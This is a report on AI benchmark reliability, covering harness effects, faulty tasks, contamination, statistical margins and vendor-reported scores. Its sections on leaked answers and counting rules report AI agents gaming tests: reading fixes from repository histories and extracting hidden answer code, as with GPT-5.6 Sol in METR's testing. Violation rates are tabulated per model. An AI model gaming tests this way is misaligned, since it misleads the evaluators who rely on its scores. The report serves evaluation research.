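Researchers can find out how much the model and the harness each contribute to a score by running several models on several harnesses and comparing every combination. Zhang and colleagues did this with 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. Their minimal harness could not condense the context or recover from errors. The improved harness could do both, and the full harness also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state.

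| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |

A different model scores highest on each harness. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model on a fixed harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the harness often matters more than the model when tasks are long and the models have similar ability.

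That result was likely because Zhang and colleagues chose three models that were close together on an existing leaderboard and three harnesses that ranged from crude to elaborate. Some of the reversals are also fragile. Kimi's lead over GPT-5.4 on the improved harness, for example, is half a point, or one attempt in 200. The experiment shows that changing the harness can affect a score more than switching between closely ranked models. It doesn't establish a general ratio between the two effects, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim one.

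*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, found smaller differences between established harnesses. It ran ten models on seven harnesses with 274 general office and software tasks. For nine models, the gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, ranged from 25.9 to 65.1. No harness was best for every model, but the five leading harnesses differed by only one point on average across all the tests, and much of the spread came from two weaker ones. On OpenCode, the harness with the highest average, the models ranged from 59.3 to 71.0, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice among good harnesses.

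Yao and colleagues also tested whether each model needs its own harness. They picked the best harness for each model on some tasks and tried those choices on others. Compared with using one shared harness, this changed average scores, which include partial credit, by no more than 0.14 points, but raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points.

Other experiments differ on how much the harness matters compared with the model. *How good is your harness?*, a statistical analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, finds that choosing the best harness gains about as much as choosing the best model. *Position* (2026), a paper that criticises coding benchmarks for failing to separate the effects of model and harness, cites a study in which changing the model on a fixed harness doubled or tripled the success rate. These findings can differ without contradicting each other because the comparison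 depends on which models and harnesses the researchers include. Adding a very weak model makes the choice of model seem more important, and adding a very poor harness does the same for the choice of harness.

A developer's own harness isn't reliably the best one for its models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.8 in Codex on Harness-Bench's general tasks, lower than in Claude Code (71.6) and OpenClaw (73.1). *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared developers' harnesses with a neutral one on private coding tasks and found no clear average advantage for either. With Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's harness scored 9.0 points lower than the neutral one on 61 tasks from code repositories but 23.7 points higher on 19 programming-contest tasks. The second estimate is very imprecise, with an interval from 2.6 to 44.7 points, but a different mix of the same tasks could have put either harness ahead overall.

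Harnesses with similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) describes 300 trials with three harnesses and two models, in which success rates differed by at most 8 points but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40. Arjmandi estimates that each solved task cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much on the neutral harness with Opus 4.8, and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. If an evaluator sets a low token limit, a model can therefore score lower with a wasteful harness than with an efficient one, even if its scores would be the same without the limit.

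### The dispute over a standard harness

Zhu, Sun and colleagues want evaluators to compare models on one fixed harness. They liken models to racing engines, which engineers can't compare fairly if each is in a different car. They argue that a developer's own agent is a poor choice of harness because a rival's model would be running in software designed for a different model. They want to standardise only the conditions for comparing models, not the products people use.

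The main objection to using the same harness for every model is that no harness suits them all equally. Developers may train a model with particular tools and command formats, so a "neutral" harness can resemble one company's conventions more than another's. OpenAI makes this argument about ARC-AGI-3. It trains and deploys its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes this reasoning tests them in a condition that customers seldom encounter. This puts OpenAI's models at a disadvantage even if the harness deletes every model's reasoning.

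ARC Prize had good reason to keep its harness plain. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score evidently depended heavily on what the harness's designers knew about the game. An evaluator who lets developers tailor a harness to the test may be measuring the developers' work on that test.

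François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rejected harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer, in a reply to OpenAI reported by The Decoder. This rule allows stored reasoning and compaction but excludes the hand-built harness for a known game. Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different companies might make the comparison less equal, but considered this acceptable if evaluators state the settings and costs.

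People disagree about which harness to use partly because they want to know different things. Testing models with a standard harness shows which does better with the same software and budget. This is useful to a researcher studying the models, or to a company that plans to put different models into the same product. Testing each model with its best available harness shows what a user can get from it now, which is more useful to someone buying a finished coding agent, or to a government estimating what an attacker could do. But those scores don't separate the model's effect from the harness's, and one developer may have put far more work into its harness than another.

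Evaluators can also publish both kinds of result, as ARC Prize now does. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models on at least two harnesses to show whether the ranking changes. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 do switch places between Terminus-2 and mini-swe-agent, although the evaluators' other settings also differed. A buyer who plans to use Codex would learn more from comparing GPT-5.4's 54.7% in Codex with a score for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code under the same limits than from either plain-harness ranking.

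## Leaked answers, shortcuts and faulty tasks

A model's result on a task may not reflect whether it has the skill that the benchmark's designers wanted to test. In the invoice example, a model without the skill might pass because someone left the answer key in the folder, and a model with the skill might fail because the key contains the wrong invoice number.

Suppose a model can really solve a share s of the tasks. If the grader rejects a share f of its correct solutions, and the model gets credit for a share g of the tasks it can't solve, its score is

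s(1 − f) + (1 − s)g

With s = 60%, f = 10% and g = 20%, the score is 54 + 8 = 62%. This is close to the true 60%, although 14 of every 100 results are wrong. With the same error rates, a weaker model that can solve 50% of the tasks would score 55%. The real gap of 10 points would shrink to 7, but the models would still be in the right order. The order can change if evaluators handle wrong results differently. If only the stronger model's evaluator removed every undeserved pass, that model would score 54%, one point below the weaker one.

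### Faulty tasks

In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In the first, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 tasks were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five software engineers looked at each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

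The audit describes four main kinds of fault:

- Overly strict tests demand details that the prompt doesn't mention, so they reject working solutions.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a model couldn't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work can pass.
- Misleading prompts point the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

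Low-coverage tests raise scores, while the other faults mostly lower them. The two reviews differed most on low coverage, which was the engineers' most common label on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks but the agents' label on only 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so both counts exclude any faults in those tasks.

Models evidently pass many of the tasks that OpenAI considers broken. The highest score it cites, 80.3%, equals about 587 tasks, but the agent review left only 531 sound ones, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Low-coverage tests could account for about 30 of them. On the other 26 or more, the model may have guessed what the tests expected, remembered the original code or looked it up.

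OpenAI has a stake in the result because its models compete on this benchmark, and Claude Fable 5 has a much higher published score than GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a good reason to want an independent audit. But the engineers found more faults than OpenAI's agents did, and the findings led OpenAI to retract its own five-month-old recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI had made that recommendation when it gave up on the older SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of that benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve any of the 138 consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious faults. In one, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that uses a different name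 fails. In another, the description covers one bug but the tests check the fixes for three.

The 59.4% is a share of only the tasks that were hard for o3, so it doesn't show that SWE-bench Verified was twice as faulty as SWE-Bench Pro. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, though OpenAI didn't audit the tasks that were easier for o3. If all 82 were impossible, the highest achievable score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, which would leave little room to separate them.

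#### FrontierMath before and after correction

Correcting a benchmark makes new scores more accurate, but they can no longer be compared with old ones. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original 350.

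Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, and removed 7, leaving 43. Suppose a model had solved 20 of the original 50, all among the problems that Epoch AI left unchanged. Removing the 7 problems would by itself raise its score from 40% to 47%. If its answers to all 12 corrected problems also turned out to be right, its score would be 74%.

When the same model scores higher on version 2 of FrontierMath than on version 1, the rise comes from changes to the test, chance or different settings, not from an improvement in the model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) nevertheless announced that version 2 showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical capabilities. Epoch AI has since tested a selection of older models on version 2. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcement, reports that scores rose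 while the rankings stayed broadly similar. No fixed adjustment converts an old score into a new one, as with the two versions of CVE-Bench.

### Answers remembered from training

Some SWE-bench Verified answers also seem to have leaked into training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning referred to Django adding this parameter around version 4.1. It had apparently learned this in training and used it to pass a test that a programmer working only from the description would probably have failed.

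To find out whether other models remembered the tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each one for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini could recite details of the description and the code change from only a task's identification number. Because GPT-5 had the correct answers and might have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

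This is convincing evidence that models from three developers had seen some of the tasks, but much weaker evidence of how many points they gained. A model may reproduce a fix from memory that it could have worked out anyway, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how much lower the scores would have been without the exposure. It reports that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen. This advantage may differ between models, so contamination can change their ranking as well as raise all their scores.

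OpenAI found less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. Keeping problems unpublished reduces the risk further, but some developers may still have access to them. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. This access isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but its competitors don't have the same opportunity.

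### Answers found during the test

A model with tools can also come across the answers while taking the test, as happened when Anthropic ran BrowseComp on the live web. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes two corrections to the model's scores, made after an improved detection system found answers that came from material about the benchmark instead of the intended research. Anthropic made similar corrections for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

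| Model and setup | First published score | Corrected score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | −0.24 |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | −0.24 |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | −0.71 |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 82.62% | 82.07% | −0.55 |

In the setup with several agents, one agent divides the work among others that do the searching. Opus 4.6 scored 2.84 points higher with this setup than in its best single-agent run, a difference about twelve times as large as either correction. For Sonnet 4.6, the difference was 8.06 points. When comparing BrowseComp scores from two companies, whether both used a single agent therefore matters more than leaks of this size.

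The two corrections for Opus 4.6 are equal only by coincidence, because Anthropic calculated them differently. In the single-agent run, Anthropic found three more tainted answers and marked them wrong. In the run with several agents, it found 11 among the 1,266 answers, blocked the leaked material and ran those questions again. The model then got 8 of the 11 right. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the score would have been about 85.94% instead of 86.57%. Both corrections also depend on how many tainted answers the detection system catches, and the original system had missed all the ones corrected here.

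#### Existing fixes in code repositories

Leaks are a bigger problem on SWE-Bench Pro. Programmers use a system called Git to record every change to a program, and a task built from an old version may come with the record of later changes. VentureBeat reports that an audit by Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, found that SWE-Bench Pro's containers included each program's full history, with the correct fix in it. An agent could read the fix there instead of writing one, or find it in the public copy of the program online.

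CAIS noticed agents doing both, so in the tests described earlier it blocked GitHub and hid the histories, leaving agents only a snapshot of the starting version. CAIS cautions that stronger models may find ways around these measures, and that other copies of the benchmark may still have the problem. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a broader restriction for the benchmark of that name, with all later history removed and network access cut off. Some answers are harder to remove because they are in the task itself. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found several SWE-bench Verified tasks whose descriptions spelled out the fix, including which files to change.

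Scale AI has since measured how often models took such shortcuts on SWE-Bench Pro. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used language models to review the records of successful attempts. They counted a violation only if the record showed a specific shortcut that was connected to the grade, with evidence that the agent had chosen it knowingly. Most violations involved a few recurring weaknesses, especially that agents could find the fix in a program's version history.

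| Model | Tasks passed and included in the comparison | Tasks with a confirmed violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% |

Fable 5 had violations on 24 of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, so the fall between the two models isn't just a result of comparing different tasks. But Luo and colleagues didn't give every model the same access to the network or to program histories, so the table can't show whether the newest models are less inclined to take shortcuts or simply had fewer chances. The Anthropic and OpenAI models also ran in different harnesses. The reviewing system seems fairly reliable, since it matched the human verdict on all 31 sampled attempts on which two of the researchers agreed. The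 two disagreed on another eight, which were presumably harder cases.

Cutting Fable 5's score by 73% would be wrong, because Luo and colleagues counted a task if any successful attempt at it involved a violation, and a model that looked up a fix might have been able to write one itself. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the leaked histories raised pass@1 on SWE-Bench Pro by up to 6.9% for the models affected. That study tested a different group of models, so the two findings aren't directly comparable, but the much smaller effect on scores is plausible because Opus 4.6 got most of the tainted BrowseComp questions right without the leak.

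Even a few points can matter when models are close. Gupta and colleagues also compared 66 published scores on four benchmarks with their own results. Only five published scores were higher by more than the margin of error, and four of those were on SWE-Bench Pro. Leaked fixes could explain that pattern if the developers left the repository histories in place, but so could differences in harness or settings.

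A repair can block one shortcut but leave the same information available another way, as in a case Luo and colleagues describe. They therefore recommend running new attempts after each repair, checking the passing ones again, and confirming that a model can still solve the task without a shortcut.

Artificial Analysis replaced its version of SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents in June 2026. The version history in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives no reason for the change. The newsletter article *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the firm made the same replacement in its Intelligence Index, and describes DeepSWE as having expert-vetted tasks and less risk of contamination. Those advantages may have motivated the decision, and so may Datacurve's findings, which VentureBeat had reported in late May. OpenAI's audit can't have been the reason, because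 it came out a month later.

### Counting rules for shortcuts

Evaluators who find a shortcut must still decide how to score the passes that relied on it. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solving 60 without a shortcut, passing 15 with one and failing 25. If the evaluator blocks the shortcut and reruns those 15 tasks, the model solves 8.

| Treatment of the 15 shortcuts | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60 of 100 = 60% |
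| Run them again with the shortcut blocked | 68 of 100 = 68% |
| Leave them out | 60 of 85 = 71% |
| Count them as successes | 75 of 100 = 75% |

Counting shortcuts as failures penalises a model for breaking the rules even if it could have done the work. Rerunning the tasks gives a better estimate of the model's ability, but costs more and works only if the evaluator has closed the leak. Leaving out attempts that used shortcuts can bias the result because models may be more likely to take shortcuts on hard tasks.

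The choice had an enormous effect when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. Sol had the highest detected rate of any public model that METR had tested on the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR published three estimates of Sol's 50% time horizon:

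| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. METR had few very long tasks, so their results strongly affect the fitted curve. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative tasks, which is why the middle estimate has such a wide interval.

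The counting rule also determines how Sol ranks against other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement. It judged that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on Sol's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had supplied. METR also cautions that its prompts and task wording may affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could find a different rate for the same model.

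Evaluators may agree that cheating should count as failure but disagree about what cheating is. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bars agents from using two commands that display a program's history. If the researchers can't disable the commands in advance, they fail any successful attempt that used either one, even if it revealed nothing useful. Artificial Analysis is more lenient on Terminal-Bench 4.1, where an agent may look for a published solution as long as it finds nothing and then solves the task itself. An agent that searched without success and then wrote its own fix could therefore pass under Artificial Analysis's rule and fail under the paper's.

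Artificial Analysis introduced its checks for such shortcuts in August 2026, so its earlier coding scores may include passes that would now score zero. It also publishes the share of attempts that would have passed without these checks. That share isn't comparable with Luo and colleagues' 73% for Fable 5, which is a share of tasks. Artificial Analysis advises against comparing its own rates across its benchmarks, because it checks each one differently.

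## Whether a difference is larger than chance

Even on a test with no leaks or faulty tasks, a model's score would change somewhat if the evaluator reran the test or picked other tasks of the same kind. A gap between two scores is evidence of a real difference only if it is larger than this random variation would usually produce.

### Two sources of random error

The choice of tasks is one source of chance variation. The 50 office tasks described earlier are a small sample of the office work the designers could have included. If they happened to pick many tasks that suit a particular model, its score will be higher than its success rate on office work in general.

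Scores also vary because a model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *AgentLens* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for coding agents, ran one model five times with identical settings. The model passed 15 of 32 test cases every time, failed one every time and got mixed results on the other 16. Its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, because lucky and unlucky results largely cancelled out. *AgentLens* deliberately used a mid-range model that was expected to be inconsistent, so many models would probably vary less.

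Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between identical runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model produce the same output every time, didn't remove the variation. In one pair of runs at that setting, a model produced the same reasoning for 93 tokens, then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. Only the run that searched the directory solved the task.

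Whether the choice of tasks is a source of error depends on what the reader wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. Variation between attempts affects the estimates of both, but the choice of questions affects only the estimate of accuracy on all similar questions. One model can therefore be reliably better than another on a particular list of tasks without good evidence that it would be better on similar ones. Most readers care about the similar tasks, because they want to use the model for work that isn't in the benchmark.

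### The standard error

The usual measure of random error in a score is its standard error:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives it by treating the tasks as a random sample from a much larger population. With one attempt per task, it covers both sources of error. It applies when each task is simply passed or failed, the tasks are independent of one another, there are plenty of them, and the score is not close to 0% or 100%.

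Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the 95% margin. If evaluators repeated the whole process many times with new tasks, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the model's true success rate. For a score of 55% on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the margin is

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 731) ≈ 0.036

or 3.6 points. Scale AI's leaderboard for Deng and colleagues' benchmark shows the same margin for a model at 55.00%. Not all its margins match the formula, however. It lists GPT-5.2 at 29.94%, give or take 2.15, where the formula gives 3.3.

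Both scores in a comparison have errors, so the standard error of the gap is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²)

If two independently measured scores near 55% each have a margin of error of 3.6 points, the margin on their difference is about 1.4 times as large, or 5.1 points. The common check of whether the two intervals overlap is too strict, because they overlap until the gap reaches 7.2 points.

Two equally good models would differ by more than 5.1 points about one time in twenty. A leaderboard of 25 models contains 300 pairs, so a reader who searches it for large gaps may well pick one that is due to chance.

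Repeated attempts at the same tasks don't increase n. OpenAI's three attempts at each of 34 CVE-Bench tasks aren't 102 independent results, because a task that is hard for the model on one attempt is usually hard on the next. In Miller's example, the model's chance of solving a task varies evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks. Compared with one attempt per task, two attempts reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Using the number of tasks as n therefore gives a cautious margin of error for an average over several attempts.

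Related tasks make the simple estimate of the standard error too small. Miller found that the true standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, was about three times the simple estimate, because questions about the same passage tend to be easy or hard together. SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks come from only 11 repositories, and success rates differ greatly between them. The 3.6-point margin is reasonable for further tasks from the same repositories, but probably too small for predicting a model's performance on others.

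Some published margins of error cover only the variation between runs. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, calculates its 95% intervals from five runs on a fixed set of tasks, and states this. Such an interval can be much too narrow as a guide to performance on new tasks. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, one model averaged 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points for a single run, twice as large, because it also covers variation from the choice of tasks.

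### Small tests

With 34 tasks and a score of 90%, the margin is about 10 percentage points. The formula is already rough at this size, since the top of the interval is slightly above 100%. For a perfect score, the formula gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the model could never fail.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated benchmarks with known true success rates. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and the coverage was lower on smaller tests. They recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian equivalent. For a model that solves 31 of 34 tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 77% to 97%.

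A test this small can't separate good models. Suppose one model solves 30 of the 34 tasks (88%) and another solves all 34. If the models were equally good and had four failures between them, one model would have all four about 11% of the time, so the perfect score isn't clear evidence that the second model is better.

For very small samples, statisticians often use the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval, which includes every true success rate reasonably compatible with the result. For example, a model with a true rate of 44.5% would succeed at most once in ten attempts only 2.5% of the time, so 44.5% is the upper limit of the 95% interval for one success in ten. Bowyer and colleagues note that these intervals tend to be somewhat wider than necessary.

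| Successes in ten attempts | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% |
| 1 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 2 | 3% to 56% |
| 3 | 7% to 65% |

On UK AISI's corporate-network range, even three successes in ten attempts for one model and none in ten for another would be weak evidence of a difference. If both models had the same true success rate, three successes would all go to one model about 21% of the time.

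These intervals cover only variation between attempts, because the range is a single task. A thousand attempts would measure the success rate on that network precisely, but not how much the rate would vary on other networks.

### The reversal between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6

CAIS put Opus 4.6 ahead of GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points on SWE-Bench Pro, while Scale AI put GPT-5.4 ahead by 7.2. Both gaps exceed 5.1 points, so task sampling alone does not explain the reversal. Both organisations also used the same 731 tasks, so a selection that happened to suit Opus should have helped it in both tests.

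Variation between attempts could explain part of the reversal, but probably not all of it. The two gaps differ by 13.4 points, while the 95% margin for such a difference is about 7 points. Differences in how the organisations ran the test therefore probably caused much of the reversal.

In the developers' own figures, GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 points, which is less than the 5.1-point margin. That lead could easily be due to chance, but the figures don't show that the models are equal. The true gap under the developers' conditions could be anything from about 1 point in Opus's favour to 9 in GPT-5.4's.

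The same caution applies when an independent result seems to confirm a developer's. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight models with its own measurements and found no statistically significant differences. For Claude Opus 4.1, the published score was 74.9% and Epoch AI's was 73.2%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. A published score of 79% would not have been significantly different either, so the comparison could not have detected a moderate exaggeration.

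### Comparing models task by task

The 5.1-point margin is calculated as if the two scores came from separate samples of tasks. When both models take the same test, they share some of the luck, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises both scores. A paired comparison removes this shared luck by using the difference between the models' results on each task.

In both cases of the invented example below, model A solves 60 of 100 tasks and model B solves 52, with one attempt per task. The two models get the same result on many more tasks in the first case than in the second.

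| Result | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solve the task | 50 | 30 |
| Only A solves it | 10 | 30 |
| Only B solves it | 2 | 22 |
| Neither solves it | 38 | 18 |
| A's lead | 8 points | 8 points |
| 95% margin, paired | 6.6 points | 14.0 points |

An unpaired comparison gives a margin of 13.7 points in both cases, so A's lead could be luck. But in case 1, the models' results differed on only 12 tasks, and A won 10 of them. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. In case 2, A won 30 and B won 22, a split that is quite likely to occur by chance.

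For tasks that a model either passes or fails, the paired standard error is approximately

√((u − d²)/n)

where u is the share of tasks on which the models' results differ and d is the gap between their scores. In case 1, u is 0.12 and d is 0.08, which gives a standard error of 3.4 points and a margin of 6.6.

In practice, the same tasks are often hard for different models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests the paired standard error of a gap is close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. By that rule of thumb, a gap in a paired comparison on SWE-Bench Pro would have to be about 3.6 points, instead of 5.1, to be larger than chance. The developers' 4.3-point gap might then pass that threshold, although it could still come from their different harnesses.

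Averaging over several attempts makes a paired comparison even more sensitive. For HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that the scores of two models at around 50% must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable from chance in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and 2 to 4 in a paired one with enough repeated attempts.

Detecting small improvements still takes a lot of testing. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified requires about nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point difference requires 36. These estimates are for a fixed set of tasks. Showing that the improvement extends to similar tasks may also require a larger test. In one of Miller's examples, detecting a 3-point gap 80% of the time takes about 970 questions, even with no variation between attempts.

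#### Why readers can seldom do this

Cases 1 and 2 would both be published as 60% and 52%, so a reader can't tell them apart without item-level results, which show how each model did on each task. Developers seldom publish these. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) looked for them in 16 sources that claimed a compressed model performed as well as the original. None had released item-level results for the tasks behind the claim, although three had done so for other tests. The files would typically be only a few megabytes.

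*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing results for each question should be standard practice, since every benchmark run already produces them. The main objection is that releasing questions and answers could contaminate future models. But a paired comparison needs only a list of task numbers marked pass or fail, which needn't reveal the tasks. Some public leaderboards, including SWE-bench's, already release such results. If OpenAI and Anthropic did the same for SWE-Bench Pro, anyone could pair their results, because both companies' models take the same public tasks.

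### Errors that more data doesn't reduce

More tasks reduce both kinds of random error, while more attempts at each task reduce only the error from variation between attempts. Neither corrects an error in how the evaluator set up the test. In CAIS's tests, GPT-5.4 mini scored about 12 points higher with the Codex harness than with the Terminus-2 harness. Ten times as many tasks would shrink the margin on each score from about 3.6 points to 1.1, but a difference caused by the harness would remain. Errors caused by a short time limit or a grader that rejects correct answers would also remain.

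*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines tests in which a language model grades the answers. The usual standard errors leave out the effects of choosing a particular grader and prompt. In the paper's tests on safety and political ideology, they were 53–70% smaller than estimates that included those effects. Grading more answers can make the usual interval more misleading, because it narrows around a score that still contains the grader's bias and becomes less likely to include the true value.

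Messing recommends varying the graders and prompts and averaging the results, which turns part of the setup error into variation that evaluators can measure and reduce. Testing both models under the same conditions also helps if the error lowers both scores equally, because the gap between them stays the same.

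## How vendor-reported figures differ from independent results

A developer and an outside evaluator rarely test the same model under the same conditions. When their scores differ, the developer may have exaggerated, the evaluator may have failed to elicit the model's full capabilities, or the two may have tested different versions of the model.

### How a developer produces its figures

Developers first choose which benchmarks to show. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements. Even the most popular, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half the announcements. Two announcements will therefore often have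 few benchmarks in common.

The study left out system cards and research papers, which often contain more results, so the developers' full results may overlap more than the study found. It also couldn't cover results that developers chose not to publish.

A developer's choice of which results to publish can mislead even if every score is accurate. Suppose two models are equally good overall, and each leads the other by 4 points on ten of twenty tests. If one developer publishes the ten tests its model wins and two that it loses, its average lead is 2.7 points, compared with zero over all twenty. An independent evaluator who reran only those twelve tests would confirm every score.

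Developers sometimes publish results in which a competitor's model beats their own. TecAdmin notes that in Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, while Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%.

Developers also choose how to describe a test. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of the announcements that used it described it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. Some developers also write their own tests, and OpenAI highlighted ten of its own in 2025. A company that writes a test knows in advance what earns a high score, although others can check the results if the tasks are public.

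*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues) reviews about 110 critical studies of benchmarks and concludes that commercial competition encourages developers to pursue record scores. Because the review deliberately collected papers about problems, it is better evidence of how scores can mislead than of how often they do.

#### Versions, safeguards and missing tasks

The model in a launch table may not be one that customers can use. Anthropic listed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together in its launch table, but Fable 5 is the public version and has more safeguards. OpenAI gave outside testers pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, including some that refused fewer requests. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, said the versions it tested differed slightly from the released model and planned to repeat its tests.

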